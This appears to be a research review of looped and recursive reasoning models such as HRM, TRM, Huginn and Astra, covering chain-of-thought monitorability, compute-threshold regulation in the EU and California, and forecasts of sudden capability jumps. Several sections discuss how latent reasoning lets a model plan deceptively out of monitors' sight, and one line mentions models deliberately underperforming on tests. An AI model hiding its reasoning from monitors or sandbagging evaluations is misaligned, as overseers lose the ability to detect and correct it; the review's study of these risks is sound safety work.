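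So far, interpretability tools mainly recover the answer from such loops as it takes shape. BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* describes a 30-hour project that applied the logit lens to Huginn. The lens gave nothing interpretable when used directly on the looped states, but it worked better when each state first went through Huginn's final layers. For 732 + 359, Huginn's top prediction for the third digit was 0 up to loop 22 and then changed to 9, which is correct. Stopping after 16 loops would have given the wrong sum.

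This resembles the grids decoded from HRM and TRM, which show what the network would answer at each point but not how it reached that answer. The one hint of a method was the word "adding", which the lens also produced on a word problem about cakes. But the project covered only a few kinds of prompt and didn't test whether Huginn used the information the lens decoded.

### Is latent reasoning less safe?

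Rauno Arike, who has followed this research since early 2025, thinks that developers should choose, among models of similar ability, the one that can do the least sequential computation without writing it down. Such a model has less room to work out a deceptive plan where nobody can read it. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* applies the same standard to ordinary models, so a looped model is no more worrying than an ordinary one of the same depth. Unlike with an ordinary model, however, a developer could train a looped model with few loops and later increase the number, perhaps with little or no further training.

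One commenter replied to Arike that models' ability won't stay the same. GPT-4 could solve some problems without writing out the steps that GPT-3.5 needed, but people gave it harder problems, for which it also had to write out steps, instead of asking it to write less. Looped models may likewise combine latent steps with written ones.

The evidence partly supports the commenter. Huginn gained more from a written chain of thought than the models it was compared with, and the gain grew when it looped more. Inkling 2 Mini wrote more than an equally capable model without a loop, and Sapient Intelligence recommends having HRM-Text write out its steps for maths. But in OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra wrote fewer reasoning tokens than Sol at every matched level of effort.

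A monitor needs text about the particular act it is meant to detect, so the total amount of text is also a poor measure. A model might write more than its predecessor because people give it harder work, and still be able to do more harm without writing. Suppose a harmful step would take a person ten minutes. By the UK institute's estimates, Astra could do it without a chain of thought and Sol could not, if planning harm is like solving maths problems, which nobody has shown. Arike's preference therefore makes sense even if the commenter is right about how much models will write.

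If OpenAI's November findings are right, choosing a shallow architecture would slow the loss of monitorability but not stop it, because better text prediction alone increases what a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

The post *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* argues the opposite, though its author thinks the main point is about 80% likely to be false. It predicts that written reasoning will become unreadable anyway as training intensifies. The same weights produce a model's reasoning and its answers, so training the answers to sound a certain way can also change how the reasoning sounds. Latent steps look nothing like output text, so training on the answers might affect them less. And if a model packs a whole thought into one vector, a good tool might decode that vector more easily than a string of tokens whose meanings depend on each other.

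The first premise has become more plausible since Astra, although Anwar and colleagues' training method suggests the decline isn't inevitable. Nobody seems to have tested whether latent steps are better protected from pressure on the output. The claim about decoding looks weakest. HRM keeps its work in a few compact states, but Rodrigues and Kang could not find a small set of features in them that mattered most. In Huginn, the lens recovered candidate answers and a stray word. Someone replying to the post also questioned whether latent models compress whole thoughts into single vectors. For now, giving up text would mean losing a method that partly works and relying on tools that may not work.

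### What the laboratories have disclosed

OpenAI has come closest to disclosing latent recurrence in a released frontier model. On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth, the technique behind Huginn. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused and said that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". According to Fortune (2026), he and his colleagues said that the company had limited its use of the looped design.

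None of this is as specific as Thinking Machines' description of Inkling 2 Mini, which specifies the layers and the loops. Arike guesses that Astra loops three or four times. Greenblatt pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with an adjustable setting that is currently low.

It is hard to say how reassuring a factor of two should be. Fabien Roger of Anthropic has proposed a generous definition, which counts a model as relying mainly on text unless it can perform more than 100,000 operations in sequence without producing text. One pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute considers such limits far too loose. The circuit complexity experts Irving consulted think limiting depth achieves little unless the limit is very low.

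An estimate that Arike cites supports Irving. In experiments on open models, increasing the number of layers 1.3-fold doubled the time horizon without a chain of thought. At that rate, doubling the depth would raise the horizon about sixfold. The experiments had several confounders, and Arike expects a loop to add less than new layers would, but doubling the depth could still matter a good deal. OpenAI's researchers attribute Astra's reduced monitorability to its greater intelligence, not its architecture. Outsiders can't check this without knowing the depth of both Sol and Astra.

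Training efficiency is another reason to expect more looping. When a model learns from existing text, a computer can process all the positions at once, and recurrence from one token to the next would prevent this. In reinforcement learning, the model already has to produce its tokens one after another, so recurrence slows training less. Arike suggests that this makes looped designs more practical as developers devote more of their compute to reinforcement learning.

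OpenAI says it wants to keep reasoning readable. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the company tries not to train on the chain of thought, and that it hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users partly to avoid pressure to make it look good. He also writes that the company's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing". One reason is that models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers must supervise. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he told reporters at Astra's launch that OpenAI would need to strengthen monitoring, for example by reading activations or getting models to write more.

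According to Anwar and colleagues, Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a similar mixture. The model generally writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when instructed to. *Astra is hard to monitor* cites Anthropic's risk report, which says that some of the company's training accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought.

Reporting rules help only partly. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. Those samples won't contain any reasoning that happens in the latent state.

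Anthropic's interpretability team is working on translating a model's internal activity into text, as an alternative to reading its chain of thought. In a December 2026 update on the team's priorities, Jack Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translation is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Translations can also be unfaithful, as chains of thought can, since a fluent sentence about a vector may leave out or misstate what the model uses the vector for.

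## What training-compute thresholds catch and miss

Several laws use training compute as one factor in determining which models are worth monitoring. TRM and HRM-Text fall far below all of these laws' compute thresholds.

### The limits in late 2026

| Rule | Limit | Models it applies to | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ FLOP | Models that generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video | Document the model, follow copyright law, publish a summary of the training data |
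| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | General-purpose models | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Models trained on broad data for general use | Publish a report with each release, report critical incidents; the largest companies must do more |

The two EU limits differ in legal weight. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can do, without giving a number. The figure of 10²³ is a rule of thumb from the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model above it can still be too narrow to count as general-purpose, and in exceptional cases a model below it can qualify.

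The Act itself sets the 10²⁵ threshold. A model that passes it is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore to pose systemic risk. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training starts. The developer may argue that its model is weaker than the compute suggests, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

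These rules have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU also amended the Act in 2026. The main change described in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) is later deadlines for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on what people use a system for, not on its training compute.

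The main US law is *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025). Developers of models above its training-compute threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. They must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally as well. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, a state agency must recommend whether to change these definitions.

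New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's. The act also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and takes effect at the start of 2027. A 2023 federal executive order required reports on models above the same threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and Congress hasn't passed a replacement.

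### How far below the limits the small models are

The Commission's guidelines include a formula for estimating training compute from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*N* is the number of processors, *L* the training time in seconds, *H* the peak speed of one processor in FLOP per second, and *U* the share of that peak that the run achieved. For the H100, the European Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM for ARC-AGI on four H100s for about three days, or 259,200 seconds. If they had run at full speed throughout, the total would be

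4 × 259,200 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 1 ≈ 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP

No real training run reaches the hardware's peak throughput, so this figure is an upper bound. At 50% utilization, which the Commission assumes in its examples, the total is about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Counting operations puts HRM-Text's training compute at about 10²¹ FLOP, and the hardware formula gives a similar answer. Its 16 H100s could have done 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in 46 hours at peak speed, so to do 10²¹ they must have run at about 40% of peak. That is within the 20–60% range that *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's research centre, gives as typical for large models.

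Both models are therefore at least 100 times below the EU's lower limit, 10,000 times below its upper one and 100,000 times below California's. TRM's four processors would need at least 80 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. At HRM-Text's price of $1,472 for about 10²¹ FLOP, reaching 10²³ would cost roughly $150,000 and reaching 10²⁵ roughly $15 million. (Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of $7 million for the latter.)

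Looped models make training compute harder to count. The guidelines also offer a shortcut, 6 × parameters × training tokens, which assumes that each token passes through each weight once. For HRM-Text, the shortcut gives a third of the true figure. It would underestimate TRM's compute by more, because each refinement step in training runs the network forward 21 times and backpropagates through 7 of those passes. That takes 2 × 21 + 4 × 7 = 70 FLOP per weight instead of 6, nearly twelve times as much.

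The Commission recommends the shortcut only for some language models and wants estimates accurate to within 30%, so the developer of a looped model would have to count the operations properly. An error in the estimate makes no legal difference at 10²¹ FLOP, but it could for a looped model near 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both a hardware estimate and a parameter estimate, and that regulators treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. A regulator who relied on the shortcut could then suspect a developer who had honestly reported the hardware used to train a TRM-like model.

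### Puzzle solvers are outside these laws anyway

These laws wouldn't cover TRM even if training it had taken 10²⁷ FLOP. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but only plays chess. It exceeds the lower limit, but the rules for general-purpose models don't apply to it because it isn't one. Similarly, SB 53 covers only models that are trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, and TRM meets none of these conditions.

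This seems right, because the laws use compute as a stand-in for general ability, and TRM has very little general ability. TRM shows that a model can learn a narrow skill with very little compute, but this was already clear for Sudoku, which conventional programs solve without any training.

HRM-Text is harder to classify because it generates text and answers questions on many subjects. The preamble to the AI Act suggests that a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which usually means predicting raw text. HRM-Text has enough parameters, but it learned from a fairly small set of instructions and responses. It also has trouble with code and long texts. The guidelines would let the Commission classify it as general or not.

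The answer matters little, because the developer of a general-purpose model without systemic risk has light duties. If the developer releases the model under a suitable open-source licence, the main remaining duties are to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

HRM-Text casts doubt on the reasoning behind the 10²³ FLOP figure. The Commission chose this figure because it is roughly the compute developers use to train a billion-parameter model on a lot of data. It had proposed a lower figure, but raised it after deciding that the models below 10²³ on its list were unrepresentative because they were research projects by non-commercial groups. The eight models it kept as examples range from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. HRM-Text comes from a company and used 75 times less compute than the lowest of them.

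### Why regulators use compute at all

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in 2024. They argue that training compute works well as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but that regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide what precautions a model needs. Heim is also one of the four people who wrote the study for the Commission's research centre.

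That study gives several practical reasons. Developers can estimate compute before they start training, when nobody can test the model yet. Outsiders can check the figure from hardware records without seeing the model. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small companies.

Training compute is less closely linked to ability. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting text. But Erben and colleagues say that compute correlates only weakly with average scores over many benchmarks, and doesn't reliably predict how a model will do on any single task. They also think the link has weakened as developers have shifted effort to later stages of training. DeepSeek, for example, used about 20% of R1's training compute to teach it to reason after its initial training on text.

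Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between training compute and a model's ability is too unpredictable to base laws on. Smaller models often outperform larger ones, and better data or training methods can raise a model's ability without more compute. She also objected that the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations have no clear scientific basis and will soon be out of date.

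Erben and colleagues accept much of this. They answer that the Commission can designate dangerous models below the limit and should review the limit twice a year. They would raise it to 10²⁶, because a limit of 10²⁵ already covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would like it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that regulators have time to examine each one properly.

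Much of this disagreement is about what the limit is for, a question that Erben and colleagues raise but leave to policymakers. One aim is to spot the first models to reach a new level of ability. Efficiency gains do little to undermine this aim, because the leading companies have tended to use the savings to train stronger models. If a looped architecture needed a hundredth of the compute, those companies would probably use it to train a better model with the same amount of compute as before, and that model would still be above the limit.

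The other aim is to cover every model that has reached a given level of ability. As training becomes more efficient, models can reach that level with less compute, so the threshold would have to keep falling. A regulator with a small staff couldn't keep up for long. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations suits the first aim well but is a poor fit for the second, which is where most of the worry about small models lies.

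### Cheap general models

Suppose someone could match a 10²⁶-FLOP model with a hundredth of the compute, about the smallest saving that Wang and colleagues report for HRM-Text. The new model would take 10²⁴ FLOP and cost about $1.5 million at HRM-Text's price per FLOP. The EU would require its developer to document it, but not to assess its risks unless the Commission designated it as posing systemic risk. SB 53 wouldn't apply to it.

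HRM-Text isn't evidence that this is possible. Wang and colleagues compared it only with small open models, and their training method explains more of its advantage than its loop does. So the architecture gives regulators little reason to change their compute thresholds yet.

Developers can also reduce the compute a model needs without using loops. According to Erben and colleagues, reaching 80% on the school maths problems of GSM8K once took a model with about 34 billion parameters. Later work used good synthetic data to raise the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, while adding only about 2% to its training compute. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. These gains are on one benchmark, and they note that small models still seem to lack the flexibility of larger ones across subjects.

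Gains like these can also come from modifications too small to trigger the Commission's rules. Under its guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if they can't find out the original figure, they can use a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. An additional 2% of the original compute, or even the 20% that DeepSeek used, is below a third. California's law counts fine-tuning toward a model's total, but it applies only to someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations themselves.

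Lowering the limits to HRM-Text's level, around 10²¹ FLOP, would cover a very large number of harmless projects, and regulators would have almost no way to find a developer who ignored the rule. The 2023 executive order asked companies to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. Regulators can find sites of that size from company announcements, chip sales or satellite images. But Wang and colleagues used 16 processors, which anyone can rent for two days.

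In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### Compute inherited from a teacher

HRM-Text learned partly from text written by much larger models, and the $1,472 doesn't include their compute. The total would be far larger if a law counted that compute.

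To see how much, suppose that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had written all 40 billion unique tokens of HRM-Text's training data. (In fact, several models and many people wrote them, so this overstates the teachers' share.) Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter:

2 × 405 billion × 40 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²² FLOP

| Compute included | Total for HRM-Text (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training HRM-Text itself | 1 × 10²¹ |
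| Also writing the training data | 3 × 10²² |
| Also writing nine rejected tokens for each one kept | 3 × 10²³ |
| Also training the teacher | 4 × 10²⁵ |

Depending on the method, HRM-Text is 10,000 times below the EU's upper limit or four times above it.

Under the European Commission's rules, a developer counts only the compute that directly updates the model's weights (the first row) toward the 10²³ FLOP threshold. The total for the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold must also include the compute used to generate synthetic data, including rejected samples, unless the data is public. Neither total includes the compute used to train a teacher model. Because Wang and colleagues used only openly available datasets, HRM-Text's legal total is about 10²¹ FLOP for both thresholds.

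Public data is exempt because a developer may not be able to tell synthetic text from other text once it is on the internet. Erben and colleagues add that many models can reuse the same dataset, so it makes little sense to count the compute used to generate it toward just one of them. They mention UltraFeedback, a set of answers written by 17 models. Many of those models are closed, and nobody outside the companies that built them knows how much compute they used.

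They would count the compute used to generate synthetic data only when the data depends on the current state of the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took only 10¹¹. The moves reflected what the network had learned by that stage and would have been much less useful for training a different one, so they think all of this compute should count.

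As the guidelines are worded, a developer could lower its compute total by publishing its synthetic data, but that would give the data to its competitors, which should discourage most companies. The loophole is also smaller than it looks, because a teacher model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have to generate about 12 trillion tokens, 300 times HRM-Text's unique data, to add 10²⁵ FLOP.

Counting the teacher's own training would raise the total much more, but it would give absurd results. HRM-Text and a student's class project trained on the same public maths problems would both be classed with the most advanced models in the world. Leaving the teacher's training out is the better choice, but the legal total then measures the compute used to train a model when strong teachers already exist, rather than the compute needed to develop the same abilities from scratch.

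The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered frontier models and also models distilled from them, if the distilled model's training compute cost more than $5 million. It would not have covered HRM-Text, which cost about 3,400 times less than that, and Llama 3.1 405B was itself trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, too few to count as a frontier model. A cost floor like this covers a large company that compresses its best model into a smaller one, but not a small lab that trains a model on published text.

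### Compute spent on each answer

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when people use it, which makes it poorly suited to measuring recursive reasoners. Probabilistic TRM has the same training compute as TRM but solves more Sudokus by making 400 times as many network calls per puzzle. The research version of Inkling 2 Mini also did better when it ran more loops than it had in training.

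Ordinary language models pose the same problem when they write longer chains of thought or attempt a task several times. Erben and colleagues would leave these techniques out of a limit on developers, because it is mostly users who apply them, after release. They would count the compute if a developer used the techniques during training, for example to generate practice problems. This is a reasonable division of responsibility, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants to know what a model can do.

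The gap matters more for models below the threshold, because nobody has to check whether a hundred attempts or a thousand extra loops would give them dangerous capabilities. Developers of models above the threshold must evaluate them anyway, and a good evaluation lets the model use plenty of compute when answering.

The cost of run-time compute limits misuse in a way that the cost of training does not. People can copy a trained model for almost nothing, but they have to pay for the computing behind every answer. A person with one graphics processor can run TRM 400 times longer on a Sudoku, but running a frontier model 400 times longer on a hard problem takes a large budget. Fewer people could therefore misuse a model that is dangerous only when it runs that long.

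### Other ways to choose which models to regulate

The obvious alternative is a limit based on benchmark scores, which would catch a capable model however little compute it took to train. Erben and colleagues list the drawbacks: scores depend on how testers phrase the questions, developers can train a model to do badly on purpose, and nobody can run the tests before the model exists.

A rule based on a single benchmark can overrate a small model. In 2025, a rule based on ARC-AGI-2 would have ranked TRM above Gemini 2.5 Pro. A rule based on DROP, a reading test, would have put HRM-Text ahead of models several times its size, partly because HRM-Text's training data included DROP's training questions. A varied set of tests would avoid overrating TRM, which can't attempt most of them, but it would be less effective against a model trained on material similar to every test in the set. The Commission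 says it may use benchmarks in future to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

Limits based on the cost of training would have much the same strengths and weaknesses as limits on compute. They would also need regular adjustment because computing gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.35 a year on the estimate that Erben and colleagues use. Regulators would have to decide whether salaries and failed experiments count as costs.

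Another option is to regulate developers rather than models. California does this in part, but its revenue test only adds duties for companies that have already passed the compute limit. If revenue or research spending were enough by itself to bring a company under the law, the law would cover an efficient model from OpenAI or Google, including a looped one, whatever its training compute. It would still miss small newcomers that don't need much money, such as Sapient Intelligence.

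Lawmakers can set lower thresholds for narrow fields. The 2023 executive order did this for biology, with a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The idea is that a model can be dangerous in one field without being general. Lowering the thresholds in the EU and California would not be enough to do the same, because their rules apply only to general-purpose models. For example, the Commission's guidelines exclude a model trained only to simulate physical systems, even at 10²⁴ floating-point operations.

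A training run the size of TRM's would also use at least 100 times less compute than the order's limit for biology. The puzzle results don't show whether so little compute could produce a dangerous biological model, because Sudoku has fixed rules and a supply of perfect answers, and laboratory data rarely have either. If it could, a rule would have to be based on the training data or the model's outputs, since a compute threshold would miss the training run.

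In their answer to Hooker, Erben and colleagues rely on the European Commission's power to designate models below the limit. This power is the only part of these laws that could cover a dangerous general model trained with little compute, but it has two weaknesses. First, a developer who stays below 10²⁵ FLOP has no duty to notify anyone, so the Commission has to learn about the model in some other way, such as an alert from its panel of scientists. Second, the Commission doesn't tie "the most advanced models" to a fixed level of ability, so a low-compute model that matched the best models of two years earlier might not qualify on its capabilities, even if those earlier models had seemed dangerous at the time. The Commission could still act if the model's impact was large enough.

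Erben and colleagues suggest catching dishonest developers by investigating any model that performs unusually well for the compute its developer has declared. This might also help with the first weakness. HRM-Text would stand out on such a check even though its figures appear to be honest, and a regulator could then test what else it can do.

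## Which dangers would change, and under what conditions

In July 2025, a month after HRM's release, a user called testingthewaters posted *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The post warned that the field had concentrated too heavily on large language models and was ignoring a line of research that could reach human-level AI much sooner. It named HRM as the most promising result of that research so far.

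### The warning and the forecast

The argument starts from two features of language model training. The weights stay fixed after training, while people use the model. The training text also arrives in random pieces, whereas people learn from one continuous stream of experience, using about as much power as a light bulb. The post groups HRM with CompressARC, test-time training and energy-based models (networks that repeatedly adjust an answer to improve a learned score) because they all try to get more out of each example than one training update can.

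HRM fits this description badly. It learns from batches of unrelated puzzles, its weights stay fixed after training, and it carries nothing over from one test puzzle to the next. Neither HRM nor TRM is the kind of model that most worried testingthewaters, one that never stops learning.

The forecast gave a probability of about 75% that someone would release a model before 1 February 2026 that matched GPT-4 in language with a tenth to a hundredth of its parameters, or fewer. The model would come out of this line of research, without adapting a pretrained transformer or distilling a larger model. A small company such as Sapient would probably produce it, perhaps by scaling up HRM for language and finding that "it just works".

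The post advised safety researchers to move some resources to these architectures, ask the companies building them about their safety plans, and work out what it means for a model to be aligned if its weights never stop changing. One idea was to teach such a model through interaction, much as people raise children.

### The replies

One commenter compared HRM with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself to play Go. HRM has 27 million parameters, and AlphaZero had perhaps 23 million in a standard image network. If a small network can master Go by training only on Go, a small network's good results on ARC after training for ARC aren't evidence of unusual efficiency.

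Another commenter calculated that HRM's weights take up about 54 megabytes, which leaves very little room for knowledge of the world. The brain has roughly three million times as many synapses as HRM has parameters. Testingthewaters agreed that a network of this size couldn't handle language, and expected the result from a much larger version.

Others pointed out that most new architectures don't scale, and one commenter had yet to see a promising one beat even a small GPT-2 of equal size at similar tasks. Testingthewaters replied that HRM's apparent advantage over o3-mini was so large that it would matter even if much of it disappeared at scale. HRM has about 3,700 times fewer parameters, based on a guess at o3-mini's size. But this reply assumes that the puzzle scores measure general efficiency, which the AlphaZero comparison puts in doubt.

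A prediction market on the forecast stood at 12% and later 9%. Testingthewaters also became less confident after ARC Prize found that an ordinary transformer worked nearly as well in place of HRM's two modules, and after GPT-5 did well in tests of AI agents. They no longer expected a very rapid rise, but still thought the line of research as a whole deserved concern.

### How the forecast came out

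Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded the forecast "False" in January 2026, a month before the deadline. HRM-Text came out in May and is close to what the post had imagined, a version of HRM that Sapient scaled up for language. It still falls well short of GPT-4 on most of the tests that both models took. The GPT-4 scores below, in percent, are from OpenAI's 2023 technical report:

| Test | HRM-Text | GPT-4 |
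|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.7 | 86.4 |
| ARC-C (school science, unrelated to ARC-AGI) | 81.9 | 96.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 63.4 | 95.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 72.4 | 87.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.5 | 92.0 |
| DROP (reading and counting) | 82.2 | 80.9 |

The prompts differed, so small gaps in scores mean little. HRM-Text matches GPT-4 on DROP, but its training data included DROP's training questions. It is probably ahead on competition maths, where it scored 56.2% and Microsoft researchers got 42.5% from an early GPT-4. It is far behind on code.

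HRM-Text is smaller than the forecast required. GPT-4 is rumoured to have about 1.8 trillion parameters, 1,800 times as many as HRM-Text. Whether HRM-Text avoided distillation depends on whether training on text written by larger models counts as distillation. HRM-Text doesn't learn continuously, because its weights are fixed like those of any other released language model.

Even if the forecast had come true, it would have been weaker evidence than it sounds. One commenter noted that ordinary open models with about 70 billion parameters were already roughly as good as the original GPT-4 in mid-2025. Small models had already reached that level, so the forecast depended mainly on the model coming from this particular research.

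### Cheap models in many hands

Recursive reasoners would give dangerous abilities to many more people only if they were both cheap to train and more capable than the models people can already download. They are cheap to train, but they aren't more capable. Someone who wanted help with a cyberattack would do much better with a free open model such as Qwen3.8 27B than with HRM-Text, and wouldn't have to train anything.

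If a recipe like HRM-Text's did produce something better than the best open models, companies could no longer rely on one of the main defences, which is to guard a model's weights or not release them. A few people could run the recipe in two days on rented processors, and no company could take it back once it was published.

HRM-Text's recipe has a built-in limit, though, because much of its data came from stronger models. Such a recipe spreads abilities that already exist, and there is no evidence that it can produce a model with greater general ability than the models that supplied the data. The danger would be much greater if a small lab got the same results from human text alone, or from no text at all.

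Wang and colleagues present cheap training as a benefit because it would let academic groups and even individuals build models from scratch. It would also help safety researchers, who could train several versions of a model that differ in one respect and compare their behavior. This is impractical when each run costs millions.

### A sudden jump from a new method

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has made the most detailed case that a new method could arrive suddenly and overturn current plans. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a small group will need at most two years to turn an obscure type of AI into superintelligence, and may do it in a single training run. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

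Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He thinks the cortex starts out random and runs a single learning algorithm across about 100 million similar units. The brain's design has to fit in the genome and differs little from a chimpanzee's, yet people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. He concludes that some fairly simple way of learning is far more powerful than anything in language models, and that somebody will eventually find it.

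He guesses that training such a system would take about one gaming graphics card and less than a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. A thousandth would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 20 times what HRM-Text used. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train one, and governments that monitored every large data centre would miss most of them.

Byrnes also expects only 0 to 30 person-years of work between the first impressive version of the new method and superintelligence. He argues that a language model picks up human abilities quickly by imitating text, but it is unclear how to take it much further. A system that has to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did, is useless for most of its development. By the time it reaches human level, it has already solved the hard problems, and more training takes it past that level. He thinks the new method is probably 5 to 25 years away.

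He expects AI that builds a model of the world, uses it to plan, and learns from rewards. HRM and TRM differ from this because they learn from correct answers, and HRM resembles the brain mainly in running at two speeds. They do match his description of how the dangerous method will look beforehand, as a niche technique that beats a few benchmarks while most people ignore it. But so do many techniques that never become important, so the match is very weak evidence that HRM or TRM is that method.

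A long reply beneath *Foom & Doom 1* argues for a slower rise in AI capabilities. Someone would first build an inefficient version of the new method, run it on a large cluster and probably combine it with language models, because that would give useful results sooner. The core of today's language models is also simple enough to explain in about 30 pages, yet it still took years of work to reach their current abilities.

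The reply also questions the AlphaZero example. In Go, ten times the compute improved the program by perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human players. A skilled player is about 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5, so closing that gap took roughly 30 to 300 times the compute. For AI that matches top people more generally, the reply estimates a gain of only 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. If that rate held over the whole gap of 5.5, closing it would take about 40,000 times the compute, which would be hard to manage within a few weeks or on one graphics card.

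The development of recursive reasoners so far fits the reply's prediction. Sapient took eleven months to get from HRM to HRM-Text, adding instruction data, text from larger models and fixes for unstable training. HRM-Text made a moderate gain over a plain transformer with the same compute. Meanwhile, larger companies have put loops into ordinary language models. But this is only one case, and Byrnes wouldn't count it as a new paradigm.

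Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) grants that human-level AI may need a new method, but denies that this puts it far off. It estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *T* years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than *x* further years is

*T* / (*T* + *x*)

The transformer is nine years old. The formula gives even odds of a successor of similar importance within nine years, and a 25% chance within three. These numbers are rough because the formula ignores everything specific to AI. The post also argues that a new method probably wouldn't bring a jump, because companies will look for one only when language models stop improving, and they already have the data centres to scale it up. Progress would then probably resume where it had stopped, at about the same rate. This argument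 makes sense if the new method needs a lot of compute. If Byrnes is right about the graphics card, the first group to succeed might not be one of those companies.

Language models might also find the new method themselves. Ruthenis suggests in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that they may become able to invent kinds of AI outside deep learning if their ability to do conceptually new mathematics keeps growing. Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools.

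### Hidden planning

A model needs more than unreadable steps to plan secretly against its users. It also needs a goal for the plan to serve, enough knowledge to predict how people will react, and some way to act:

| Requirement | TRM | HRM-Text | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of people and institutions | None | Some | Extensive |
| Training to achieve goals through many actions | No | No | Yes |
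| Ability to use tools | No | Not as released | Yes |
| Layers it can run before writing anything | 672 per Sudoku | 128 per token | Undisclosed |

TRM plans in the narrow sense that it finds routes of more than 110 steps through a maze. The route is its answer, and anyone can check it. Its training never rewards an effect on anything outside the grid, so it gives TRM no incentive to deceive people. TRM also has no information about anyone it could deceive.

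HRM-Text stores some facts about the world and does much of its computation without writing it out as text. But it was trained only to respond to instructions, and its fast module's state resets to fixed values at each new token. A plan spanning many tokens would have to persist in the text or in the vectors the model stores for earlier tokens, as in an ordinary transformer.

Training a deeply looped language model by reinforcement learning on long tasks could supply everything in the table. Developers already train ordinary language models this way, so this would be a small step. If reports about Astra's recurrent depth are right, OpenAI has already taken it, at least partly. This danger depends more on how much Astra's written reasoning still reveals its plans than on TRM's Sudoku results.

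### Models that never learned from human text

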